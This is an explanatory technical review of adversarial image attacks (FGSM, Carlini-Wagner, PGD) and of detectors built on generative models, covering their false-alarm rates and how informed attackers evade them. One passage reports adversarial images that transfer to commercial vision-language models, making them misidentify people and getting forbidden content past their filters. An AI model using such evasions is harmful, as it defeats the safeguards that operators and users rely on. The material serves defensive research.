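# Detecting adversarial images with generative models, and the cost in false alarms on clean images

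## Adversarial images, detectors and false alarms

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually imperceptibly, so that a classifier mislabels it. For images, the alteration is a set of small changes to pixel values. One defence is to add a detector alongside the classifier to flag adversarial inputs. Many detectors use a generative model, which learns the distribution of clean images, meaning images that nobody has altered to mislead the classifier. The detector flags an input that fits this model badly, or that fits badly with the label the classifier gave it. Some clean images also fit badly, and the share of clean images that a detector flags, its false-alarm rate, largely determines whether it is usable.

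### How attacks alter an image

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a label of their choosing, and for every network and every image they studied, they found one that was hard to see. In one demonstration, AlexNet, an early deep network for photographs, classified every altered picture as an ostrich. Random noise was much less effective. When the researchers added enough of it to make handwritten digits hardly readable, a network still classified about half of them correctly. It classified none correctly after adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large.

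Whether a change to an image counts as small depends on how it is measured. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) list the three measures in common use: the number of pixels changed ($L_0$), the Euclidean distance between the two images ($L_2$), and the largest change to any single pixel value ($L_\infty$). They add that none matches human perception perfectly. On CIFAR-10, a widely used set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, experimenters usually let the attacker change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

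Two attacks recur throughout the literature on detectors. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel value in a single step by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction increases the classifier's loss $J$ on the true label $y$.

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

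They argue that such a crude step works because networks behave almost linearly. If an image has $n$ pixel values and their weights have average size $m$, the step can shift a unit's activation by about $\epsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network with an error rate of about 1% on clean digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

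The Carlini-Wagner attack is slower and usually changes the image less. It minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that keeps falling until the wanted label outscores every other label by a chosen margin. A larger margin makes the classifier more confident in the wrong label but generally requires a larger change. Carlini and Wagner built the attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attack succeeded on every image. Any defence that works against weak attacks, including a detector, may therefore still fail against stronger ones. Both attacks are still used as tests. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026), for example, evaluates its detector on these and other attacks.

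An attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a review of detectors, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) note that targeted attacks need larger changes to the image and succeed less often. But targeted attacks are potentially more damaging, since the attacker controls what the system does next.

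### What the attacker knows

A detection rate means little unless it is reported with what the attacker knew. A white-box attacker knows the classifier, the detector and its threshold. A grey-box attacker knows everything about the classifier but nothing about the detector. A black-box attacker has no inside knowledge of either, but can usually submit images and see the results.

The meaning of "grey-box" varies between sources. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, use it in the sense just given, which is a common assumption in work on detectors. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, applies it to anything between white-box and black-box, and Aldahdooh and colleagues apply it to an attacker who has the training data but does not know the classifier's architecture. Two papers can therefore report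 results "under a grey-box attack" from quite different experiments. In the sense used by Wang and colleagues, a grey-box test shows how well a detector catches attacks that were not designed to evade it. Catching an attacker who has studied the detector is much harder, and NIST gives the worst case as the main reason for running white-box tests.

Black-box attackers can still do harm because adversarial examples transfer between models. Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool one network often fooled another, even one trained on different data. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, showed that adversarial images also transfer to commercial vision-language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Without access to the models' internals, the researchers made them misidentify people in pictures, or got forbidden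 content past their filters, in 22% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model and the task.

### Detection beside adversarial training

The main alternative to a detector is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the classifier's training data. In the MNIST experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, it reduced the error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly improved accuracy on clean digits. On harder image sets, it reduces accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the 8-step limit labelled 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of images under attack correctly, while the best ordinary model reached 99.5% on clean images. Some of that difference comes from architecture. When Bunzel matched each robust model with an ordinary model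 of the same or a similar design, the average loss in clean accuracy on this benchmark was 7.6 percentage points.

A detector doesn't change the classifier, so the labels on clean images stay as accurate as before, but false alarms cause some of them to be withheld. These withheld answers can be about as common as a robust model's errors on clean images. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% withholds an answer on one clean image in twenty, while the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison gives a wrong answer on about one in sixteen. Withholding an answer is often better than giving a wrong one, because the system can say "don't know" or hand the image to a person. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) considered semi-autonomous machines, in which an alarm would switch off autonomous operation and call for a human, so frequent false alarms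 would be disruptive.

Metzen and colleagues built a supervised detector, meaning one that learns from known attacks. They attached a small network to the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier and trained it to distinguish 45,000 clean images from an adversarial version of each. It did so surprisingly well, and detectors trained on one attack also caught similar and weaker ones. But there is no guarantee that they will catch a different kind of attack, and new attacks are easy to invent.

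An unsupervised detector learns only from clean images, so it can't overfit to a particular attack. Most detectors that use generative models are unsupervised. They work if attacks look unlike clean images and new clean images look like the training images, whereas supervised detectors work if future attacks resemble past ones. Many false alarms come from new clean images that differ from the training images.

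### Generative models

A generative model represents how data are distributed, and many can also produce new samples. A detector computes a number for each input, called the detection statistic, and compares it with a threshold. The families of generative models below differ in which statistics a detector can compute from them.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ turns a random vector $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training set. Training looks for

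$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big],$$

so the discriminator improves at spotting generated images while the generator improves at producing images that pass. Afterwards a detector can use either half. It can read off $D(x)$, or it can search for the $z$ whose image $G(z)$ comes closest to the input and measure the distance that remains, the reconstruction error. A GAN does not supply a likelihood for a given image. One variant, the auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), also handles class labels.

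Autoregressive models and flows do supply a likelihood, and for that reason they count as density models. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN goes through the image in a fixed order, row by row, and predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. The likelihood of the whole image is the product of these predictions:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A flow also computes the likelihood of an image $x$, but it uses a learned reversible function $f$ that maps images to points in a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. It combines the density at $f(x)$ with a correction for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes space around $x$.

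An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from that code. The code has room only for the regularities of the training images, so an input without those regularities should have a high reconstruction error. A variational autoencoder adds a probability distribution over codes, so it can also generate new images and compute a lower bound on an image's likelihood.

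Diffusion models are trained by gradually adding noise to clean images and teaching a network to remove it at every noise level. The trained network can then generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. By learning to remove noise, the network also learns to estimate which small changes would make a noisy image more probable. A detector can use that estimate, or it can add noise to an input, have the model remove it, and compare the result with the input.

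### Why a model of clean images might catch an attack

These detectors rely on the hypothesis that adversarial examples lie in regions of low probability. Szegedy and colleagues described them as low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by randomly sampling around an image. *PixelDefend* (Song et al., 2017) stated the version that detectors use, which is that most adversarial examples fall in low-probability regions of the distribution that produced the training data, even though they differ very little from clean images. It supported this claim with likelihoods from a PixelCNN. A classifier has seen few or no training images in those regions, so training has done little or nothing to make its labels correct there.

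Attackers have plenty of room outside the set of real photographs. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) generated images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier assigned to a given class with more than 90% confidence. They estimated that those images spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real photographs of a class spread over 10 to 20. Almost everything the network would confidently label "cat" is therefore nothing like a cat, and because such images extend across nearly every dimension, a photograph of a truck is never far from one.

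This is weaker support for detection than it may seem. An attack moves a clean image only a very short distance, and the size of the region it enters does not determine whether the likelihood drops enough over that distance for a model to detect the change. Tanay and Griffin, in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), also disputed that rarity is the root of the problem. They objected that the pocket hypothesis does not explain what would create the pockets, and they traced adversarial examples to class boundaries that run close to the data at a slight tilt. If they are right, a detector could still work, provided that crossing such a boundary moves an image noticeably away from the clean data. Rare images need not be adversarial, however, so a detector that treats them all as adversarial will raise false alarms on unusual clean images.

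A second version of the hypothesis uses the predicted label. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a handwritten "6" that an attacker has altered so that the classifier reads "7". The image may be quite ordinary as a digit but very unusual as a "7". A class-conditional model, which represents each class separately, allows the detector to compare the image with clean examples of the predicted class. The detector uses $p(x \mid \hat{c})$, where $\hat{c}$ is the predicted label, instead of $p(x)$. Wang and colleagues turned to this version because ordinary GANs had performed poorly. The discriminator often missed the alteration, and the reconstruction error hardly changed. The approach needs a model whose output actually depends on the label it receives, which is not easy to achieve.

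### Two error rates and a threshold

Whatever the model, the detector gives each image a single score, sometimes by combining several. Suppose that higher scores are more suspicious, as with reconstruction error (for likelihoods, lower values are more suspicious). The detector flags every image whose score exceeds a threshold. The counts below are invented, for a set of 1,000 clean images and 200 adversarial examples.

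| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Adversarial examples | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags, here 160 of 200, or 80%. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of clean images that it flags, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Neither rate changes if attacks become more or less common, because the first is calculated only from adversarial examples and the second only from clean images.

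Papers differ in which images they count in each row. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only successful adversarial examples towards the detection rate, leaving out altered images that the classifier still labels correctly. Including these failed attacks could raise or lower the rate, depending on whether the detector catches them more or less often than successful ones. An alarm on a clean image counts as false even if the classifier mislabelled the image, although withholding it may have been useful.

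Someone who finds 40 missed attacks too many can lower the threshold. The detector might then flag 180 of the 200 adversarial examples but also 120 of the clean images, for a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 12%. Lowering the threshold can never reduce either rate, because every image above the old threshold is also above the new one. If all adversarial examples scored higher than all clean images, a threshold in the gap would avoid both errors. In practice the scores overlap, and within the overlap, lowering the threshold to catch more attacks risks flagging more clean images. Reducing both errors at once requires a statistic that separates the two groups better.

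## Flagging images that a density model finds unlikely

The simplest way to use a density model as a detector is to flag every image whose likelihood falls below a threshold. Such a detector needs no access to the classifier. Song and colleagues built one from their PixelCNN.

### Scoring an image with PixelCNN

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for each of its 32 by 32 pixels. For each number in turn, PixelCNN computes a probability for each of the 256 possible values. The detector looks up the probability of the value that is actually there. In a patch of clear sky the next value is easy to predict, and a probability of 1/4 costs $-\log_2(1/4) = 2$ bits. A probability of 1/256, which is no better than blind guessing, costs 8 bits. Adding up the costs gives the negative log-likelihood of the whole image, and dividing by the number of dimensions $D$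 (here 3,072) gives its bits per dimension:

$$\mathrm{BPD}(x) = -\frac{1}{D}\log_2 p(x)$$

A low figure means the model finds the image likely. Song and colleagues found that attacks changing each pixel value by at most 8 steps systematically raised the figure. Random noise of the same size also raised it but hurt the classifier much less, lowering its accuracy from 92% on clean images to 87%. A grainy but harmless photograph can therefore set off a false alarm.

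To turn the likelihood into a decision, Song and colleagues ranked each input among the training images. If $T$ of the $N$ training images are no more likely than the input, its p-value is

$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}.$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an input at least as likely as only 499 of them has a p-value of about 0.01. If new clean images are distributed like the training images, flagging every input with a p-value of 0.01 or less gives a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The p-values of the CIFAR-10 test images were almost uniformly distributed, as expected under this assumption. But those images come from the same collection as the training images, and photographs from another source could have low p-values much more often.

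Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, tested a detector of this kind with a pretrained PixelCNN. Clean CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.02 bits per dimension (about 9,280 bits per image). The detector flagged any image above 4.68 bits per dimension (about 14,380 bits per image), a threshold that only 1% of clean images exceeded. The researchers then altered images with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small gradient steps, again changing each pixel value by at most 8. The detector flagged 99.7% of the altered images.

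### When the attacker also has the density model

That attack was not designed to evade the detector. Uesato and colleagues next considered an attacker with access to the PixelCNN, who looks for changes that both mislead the classifier and raise the image's likelihood. At the same threshold, with its 1% false-alarm rate, the detection rate fell from 99.7% to 0%.

The test permits this because it is one-sided, flagging images only when their likelihood is too low. Song and colleagues had noticed that changes that lower an image's probability are relatively easy to detect, unlike changes that raise it. The attacker does not need to raise the likelihood, because an average clean image can lose about 5,100 bits before it reaches the threshold.

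Moving the threshold doesn't help either, because the informed attack produced adversarial examples with higher likelihood than the clean images they came from. Wherever that holds, any threshold that catches an adversarial example also flags its clean original, so the detection rate can't exceed the false-alarm rate on the same images. An upper limit on likelihood would catch adversarial examples that go above it, but an attacker who knew both limits could aim between them.

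Song and colleagues had argued that it should be difficult to fool both the classifier and the density model, because they trained the two separately and the changes that make an image more probable should therefore be largely unrelated to those that mislead the classifier. But unrelated changes need not conflict, and an attacker who can adjust 3,072 values has enough freedom to make both.

They made this argument about PixelDefend itself, which repairs images instead of flagging them. It replaces each pixel value in order with the most probable value within 16 steps of the original. With an otherwise undefended classifier and attacks of up to 8 steps, it raised accuracy under the strongest attack they tried from 0% to 46%. It also changed clean images, which lowered accuracy on them from 92% to 85%. Uesato and colleagues later attacked PixelDefend with a method that does not need the system's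 gradients and reduced its accuracy to 10%.

### Modelling features instead of pixels

Other detectors apply a density model to the classifier's features, the numbers that one of its inner layers outputs for an image. Features are easier to model than pixels. A late layer may output only a few hundred numbers, compared with 3,072 pixel values, and training has drawn images of the same class together and removed much of the variation unrelated to the label. A fairly simple density for each class can then fit well.

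Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, describe an early detector of this kind by Feinman and colleagues, which uses kernel density estimation. It takes the predicted label $\hat{c}$ and centres a small Gaussian on the features $z_i$ of each of the $N$ training images in that class. The density at the features $z$ of a new image is, up to a constant,

$$f(z \mid \hat{c}) \propto \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

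where $\sigma$ sets the width of the Gaussians. The detector flags the image if this density is too low, which happens when few training images of the class have similar features.

A single Gaussian per class is simpler still. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare their own method with a detector by Lee and colleagues that fits such Gaussians to the last layer. Its statistic is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class,

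$$M(z) = \min_c \sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)},$$

where $\mu_c$ is the mean of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ the covariance. This distance takes the spread of the clean images into account, so a deviation counts for more in a direction in which they hardly vary.

The detector that Miller and colleagues propose, ADA (anomaly detection of attacks), models each class with a mixture of several Gaussians. Where a layer outputs only non-negative numbers, it takes their logarithms first, since a Gaussian would otherwise give probability to negative values that can't occur. ADA also looks for two signs of an attack at once. An adversarial example should be unusual for the class that the classifier predicts and too typical of the class it came from. The detector doesn't know the original class, so it takes the likeliest class other than the predicted one. It then computes the probabilities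 of these two classes twice, once from the feature densities ($P$) and once from the classifier's output ($Q$), and measures the disagreement:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{c} P_c \log \frac{P_c}{Q_c}$$

Suppose the classifier gives 95% to "7" and 5% to "6", while the densities give 20% and 80%. The statistic is then about 1.9. If the two sets of probabilities agreed, it would be zero.

A serious drawback of late layers is that they discard much of what the classifier doesn't need to choose a label, possibly including traces of the attack. An attack also pushes these features towards the wrong class, so an adversarial example can look like an ordinary member of that class. Miller and colleagues cite a test by Carlini and Wagner in which 80% of attacked CIFAR-10 images had a higher kernel density than their clean originals. ADA therefore models several layers and uses the largest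 disagreement. On CIFAR-10, this came from one of two earlier layers in 77% of cases and from the layer just before the output in the other 23%.

Miller and colleagues also found that modelling a whole layer at once can hide a change that affects only a few features. Their best version models every pair of features separately, or 79,800 pairs for a layer of 400 features. They tested it on an attack that alters only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean image (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Whole-layer models reached 0.94 and the pairwise version reached 0.99. Counting the separate white regions in the image reached 0.97.

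On CIFAR-10, the pairwise version caught 81% of Carlini-Wagner attacks while flagging 12% of clean images, and 96% while flagging 28%. False alarms were more common on clean images that the classifier mislabelled, with 19% of those flagged at the setting that flagged 12% overall.

Miller and colleagues also ran a white-box test, with the false-alarm rate set to 14%. Their attack changed one pixel value at a time and kept each change that brought it closer to success. At most about 25% of attempts fooled the classifier and escaped detection. This looks far better than PixelCNN's result, but a better search might succeed more often, so 25% is a lower bound on what an informed attacker can achieve.

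### Unfamiliar images with high likelihoods

Thresholding the likelihood also assumes that images unlike the training set will have low likelihoods. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that this assumption can fail badly. They trained Glow, a flow, on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39, where fewer bits means a higher likelihood. The average log-likelihood was therefore about 3,300 bits higher for a house number than for a CIFAR-10 test image. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder showed the same effect, and averaging five separately trained flows hardly changed it. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not favour CIFAR-10 images.

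The explanation that Nalisnick and colleagues offer starts from the average image $x_0$, which is similar in the two datasets. If $q$ is the unfamiliar distribution and $p^*$ the training distribution, with covariances $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$, then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2_{x_0} \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\}.$$

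"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" shows that, for a simplified version of Glow, the log-likelihood curves downwards around $x_0$, so the dataset that varies less has the higher average likelihood. The house numbers in SVHN vary less than CIFAR-10 images and, in the paper's phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The approximation is crude, but it correctly predicts that moving every pixel value in images towards mid-grey raises their likelihood.

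Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* by comparing the likelihoods of images from many datasets with their sizes after ordinary lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and compressed size was stronger than −0.9. Compressed file size would have detected unfamiliar images about as well as the density model.

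This bias can let simple adversarial images pass, whatever they show. It probably also makes false alarms most likely on clean images with the most fine detail.

### Attempts to repair the likelihood

One repair is to flag images that are too likely as well as those that are too unlikely. It rests on a property of high-dimensional distributions. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the centre has the highest density, about 2,200 bits above that of a typical sample. But samples almost never fall near it, because nearly all of them lie about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ units away. The region where samples do fall is called the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, test whether a batch of $M$ images belongs to it by computing

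$$\hat{\epsilon} = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat{H}\right|,$$

where $\hat{H}$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. They set the threshold on held-out clean images.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false alarm rate of about 1%, the test flagged every batch of ten house-number images but only 42% of pairs. It flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs in different classes. For a flow trained on faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images and new faces overlapped so closely that no threshold could have separated them. The test is weakest on single images, which are what a detector of adversarial examples usually has to judge. *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Density Ratio Estimates* (Gondara, 2017) also compares sets of images, and *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for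 Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) works on batches. The 2026 paper criticises earlier fixes for reducing everything a model has learned to one or a few numbers, and instead uses likelihoods from many parts of the model.

*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) uses a flow's reversible function to turn an image into noise, then tests whether the noise looks like a sample from a standard Gaussian. Nalisnick and colleagues got uneven results in 2019 with an earlier test that checked only the noise's distance from the Gaussian's centre. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the earlier test caught 87% of pairs of ImageNet photographs but only 9% of pairs of house numbers.

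A different kind of repair divides the likelihood by that of a second model. Ren and colleagues suspected that backgrounds dominate the likelihood, so they trained a background model on images in which they had replaced some pixel values at random. Their score is

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x),$$

where $p_{\theta_0}$ is the background model. If both models capture the background equally well, it cancels out. The score worked much better than plain likelihood on images, but they chose the amount of random replacement with the help of other unfamiliar images. *Resultant* (2024) shows that the method has no guarantee of helping. It improves the average separation only if the background model gives unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than clean ones.

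Serrà and colleagues use a file compressor as the second model. They subtract the compressed size $L(x)$, in bits per dimension, from the negative log-likelihood:

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{D}\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

The table gives their AUROC figures for PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, trained on CIFAR-10.

| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood alone | With complexity correction |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.002 | 1.000 |
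| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 (other everyday classes) | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet (varied photographs) | 0.642 | 0.589 |

The correction works very well on simple images, hardly changes the result on CIFAR-100 and makes it worse on TinyImageNet. It removes the bias towards simplicity, but leaves little to distinguish unfamiliar images from training images when the two are about equally complex.

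Work on the underlying problem continues. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) builds on an account that *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) also develops. For clean images from a distribution $P$ and unfamiliar ones from $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = \big[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(P\|p_\theta)\big] + \big[H(Q) - H(P)\big].$$

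The first bracket is large if the model fits the clean images much better than the unfamiliar ones. But if the unfamiliar images have much lower entropy $H$, meaning that they vary less, the second bracket can outweigh it. The 2026 paper proves that increasing the entropy of the unfamiliar images improves detection, and confirms the effect on ten pairs of datasets. The unfamiliar images can't be identified in advance, so any such change must affect them more than it affects clean ones.

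How well these scores work depends on what the unfamiliar images are like. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that plain likelihood is the best possible detector if unfamiliar inputs are uniformly distributed, which real photographs are not. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) interprets several of the repairs as likelihood ratios, each with its own implicit model of the unfamiliar data. For example, the implicit model in the complexity correction assigns higher probability to images that compress well.

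Adversarial examples fit these implicit models poorly because each is almost identical to a clean image. A correction that works on images of house numbers could even make adversarial examples harder to detect. Attacks that aren't designed to evade the detector tend to add fine, irregular detail, which makes an image both less likely and harder to compress. Subtracting the compressed size may therefore remove part of the signal that made adversarial examples detectable with PixelCNN.

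## Why class-conditional likelihoods barely register a wrong label

A detector can instead use the likelihood $p(x \mid y)$ of an image $x$ under the label $y$ that the classifier gave it. A class-conditional density model that supplies this likelihood for every label can also do the classifying. A generative classifier computes the probability of each label with Bayes' theorem,

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')},$$

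and, if all classes are equally common, picks the label under which the image is most likely. Ordinary classifiers, known as discriminative classifiers, learn $p(y \mid x)$ directly and provide no likelihood.

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built a detector in the hope that an image would have a low likelihood under the wrong label, as when an attacker passes off a "6" as a "7". The detector flags an image if its likelihood under the predicted label is too many standard deviations below the average for that class.

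This could work even though plain likelihoods often fail to expose unfamiliar images, because a generative classifier can only be accurate if images are less likely under wrong labels than under right ones. But in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) found that the drop in likelihood is usually much too small to detect.

### What a label is worth in bits

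Training minimises the average negative log-likelihood of images together with their labels, which splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}[-\log p(x)] + \mathbb{E}[-\log p(y \mid x)]$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the image, and the second is the number needed to encode the label once the image is known. A model that ignores the classes and gives each of ten labels a probability of 10% uses $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits for the label. At 3.5 bits per dimension, a CIFAR-10 image takes about 10,750 bits. Learning the classes perfectly therefore reduces the total by only about 0.03%. Predicting pixel values slightly better, by 0.01 bits per dimension, reduces the total by about 31 bits.

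Training on likelihood alone therefore tends to produce poor classifiers. When Fetaya and colleagues trained a class-conditional PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 in the usual way, it reached 3.05 bits per dimension but labelled only 25% of images correctly. Giving the label term much more weight raised accuracy to 86%, but encoding each image then took about 890 more bits. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues, 2020) reports the same trade-off for flows on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Increasing the weight on the label raised accuracy from 67% to 76%, but it also made the flows very poor density models, going from 4.3 to 22.7 bits per dimension.

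Even an accurate and confident generative classifier needs only a small gap between labels. To give the correct label a probability of at least $1-\delta$ among $C$ classes, it is enough for its log-likelihood to exceed that of every other label by

$$\log C + \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}.$$

For ten classes and 99.999% confidence, the gap is about 14 nats, or 20 bits. (The paper's figure of "about 6" is the same gap in base-10 logarithms.) Clean images differ from each other by hundreds of times more than this. In the PixelCNN test by Uesato and colleagues, one clean CIFAR-10 image in a hundred took over 5,000 bits more than the average to encode, so an average image that takes 20 extra bits because of a wrong label still looks ordinary. Fetaya and colleagues confirmed this by scoring each test image under its correct label and under the most likely wrong one. The gap was much smaller than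 the variation between images.

This arithmetic still allows a large gap. Knowing the right label can save at most 3.3 bits, but a wrong label can add any number of bits, and under a perfect model of cats and dogs it might add thousands. However, training does almost nothing to produce such a gap. At 99.999% confidence the label term is already down to about 0.00001 bits, so widening the gap further reduces the loss by practically nothing.

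### A nearly perfect model that can still be fooled

A better density model might seem to be the solution. But Fetaya and colleagues proved that a model can match the data almost perfectly and still make confident mistakes that its likelihood does not reveal. Their counterexample has two equally common classes in a space of $d$ dimensions. Let $U(a,b)$ be the uniform distribution over all points whose distance from the origin is between $a$ and $b$ (in two dimensions, a ring or annulus). The true class densities are

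$$p(x \mid 0) = \lambda_1 U(0,1) + (1-\lambda_1)\,U(1,1+\Delta),$$
$$p(x \mid 1) = \lambda_2 U(0,1) + (1-\lambda_2)\,U(2,3),$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest change the attacker may make, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are small. Nearly all of class 0 lies in a thin shell just outside the unit ball, and nearly all of class 1 lies in a shell further out. A few points of each class lie inside the ball, where class 0 is far more common because $\lambda_1$ is much larger than $\lambda_2$. The model is exactly right about class 1. Its only error is to spread class 0 evenly over the ball and the thin shell, so that $q(x \mid 0) = U(0,1+\Delta)$.

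Suppose, for illustration, that $d = 300$, $\Delta = 0.1$, $\lambda_1 = 10^{-4}$ and $\lambda_2 = 10^{-6}$. In 300 dimensions, a ball of radius 1.1 has $1.1^{300}$, or about 2.6 trillion, times the volume of a ball of radius 1. Spreading class 0 evenly therefore leaves almost none of it inside the unit ball. A point there has a 99% chance of belonging to class 0, but the model puts that chance at

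$$q(0 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\lambda_2(1+\Delta)^d} \approx 4 \times 10^{-7}.$$

Throughout the ball, the model assigns the wrong label a probability close to 1. This hardly affects its overall fit, because only about one data point in 20,000 lies there. The model and the data differ by less than 0.003 nats in either direction, measured by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which ADA also uses.

An attacker can nevertheless reach the ball from almost half of the data. The model correctly labels every class 0 point in the thin shell, and each is at most 0.1 away from the ball. Moving such a point into the ball switches the model's label to class 1, although class 0 is still correct. The move also raises the likelihood, so a detector that flags low likelihoods misses it. The proof shows that such examples exist for any required closeness of fit, any confidence and any size of change, if the dimension is high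 enough.

The result shows that fitting the data well does not, in general, guarantee that a model is robust. A model could still be robust on a particular kind of data, and the result does not show that photographs are arranged like these shells. Some detectors can also still work. In this example, rejecting inputs whose likelihood is above a set limit would catch the attack with almost no false alarms, because the ball has the highest density under the model and contains hardly any data.

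### Flows trained on digits and photographs

Fetaya and colleagues trained versions of Glow with one Gaussian per class. Ordinary training gave 96.9% accuracy on MNIST but only 56.8% on CIFAR-10. They then tried to give the label more influence, either by increasing the weight of the label term or by reserving a small part of the flow's output for the label. These models reached about 99% accuracy on MNIST, at 1.00 to 1.10 bits per dimension, and 83% to 84% on CIFAR-10, at about 3.5 bits per dimension.

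They tested both models against the Carlini-Wagner attack and the boundary attack. The boundary attack uses only the classifier's decisions and gradually moves a misclassified image closer to the original. The detector flagged images whose total likelihood over all classes was too low. The table gives the share of attacks that fooled the classifier without being flagged. Ranges cover the two models.

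| Images | Attack | Attack ignores the detector | Attack takes the detector into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 0–1% | 14–17% |
| MNIST | Boundary | 36–43% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 0% | 3–6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | 67–72% | 100% |

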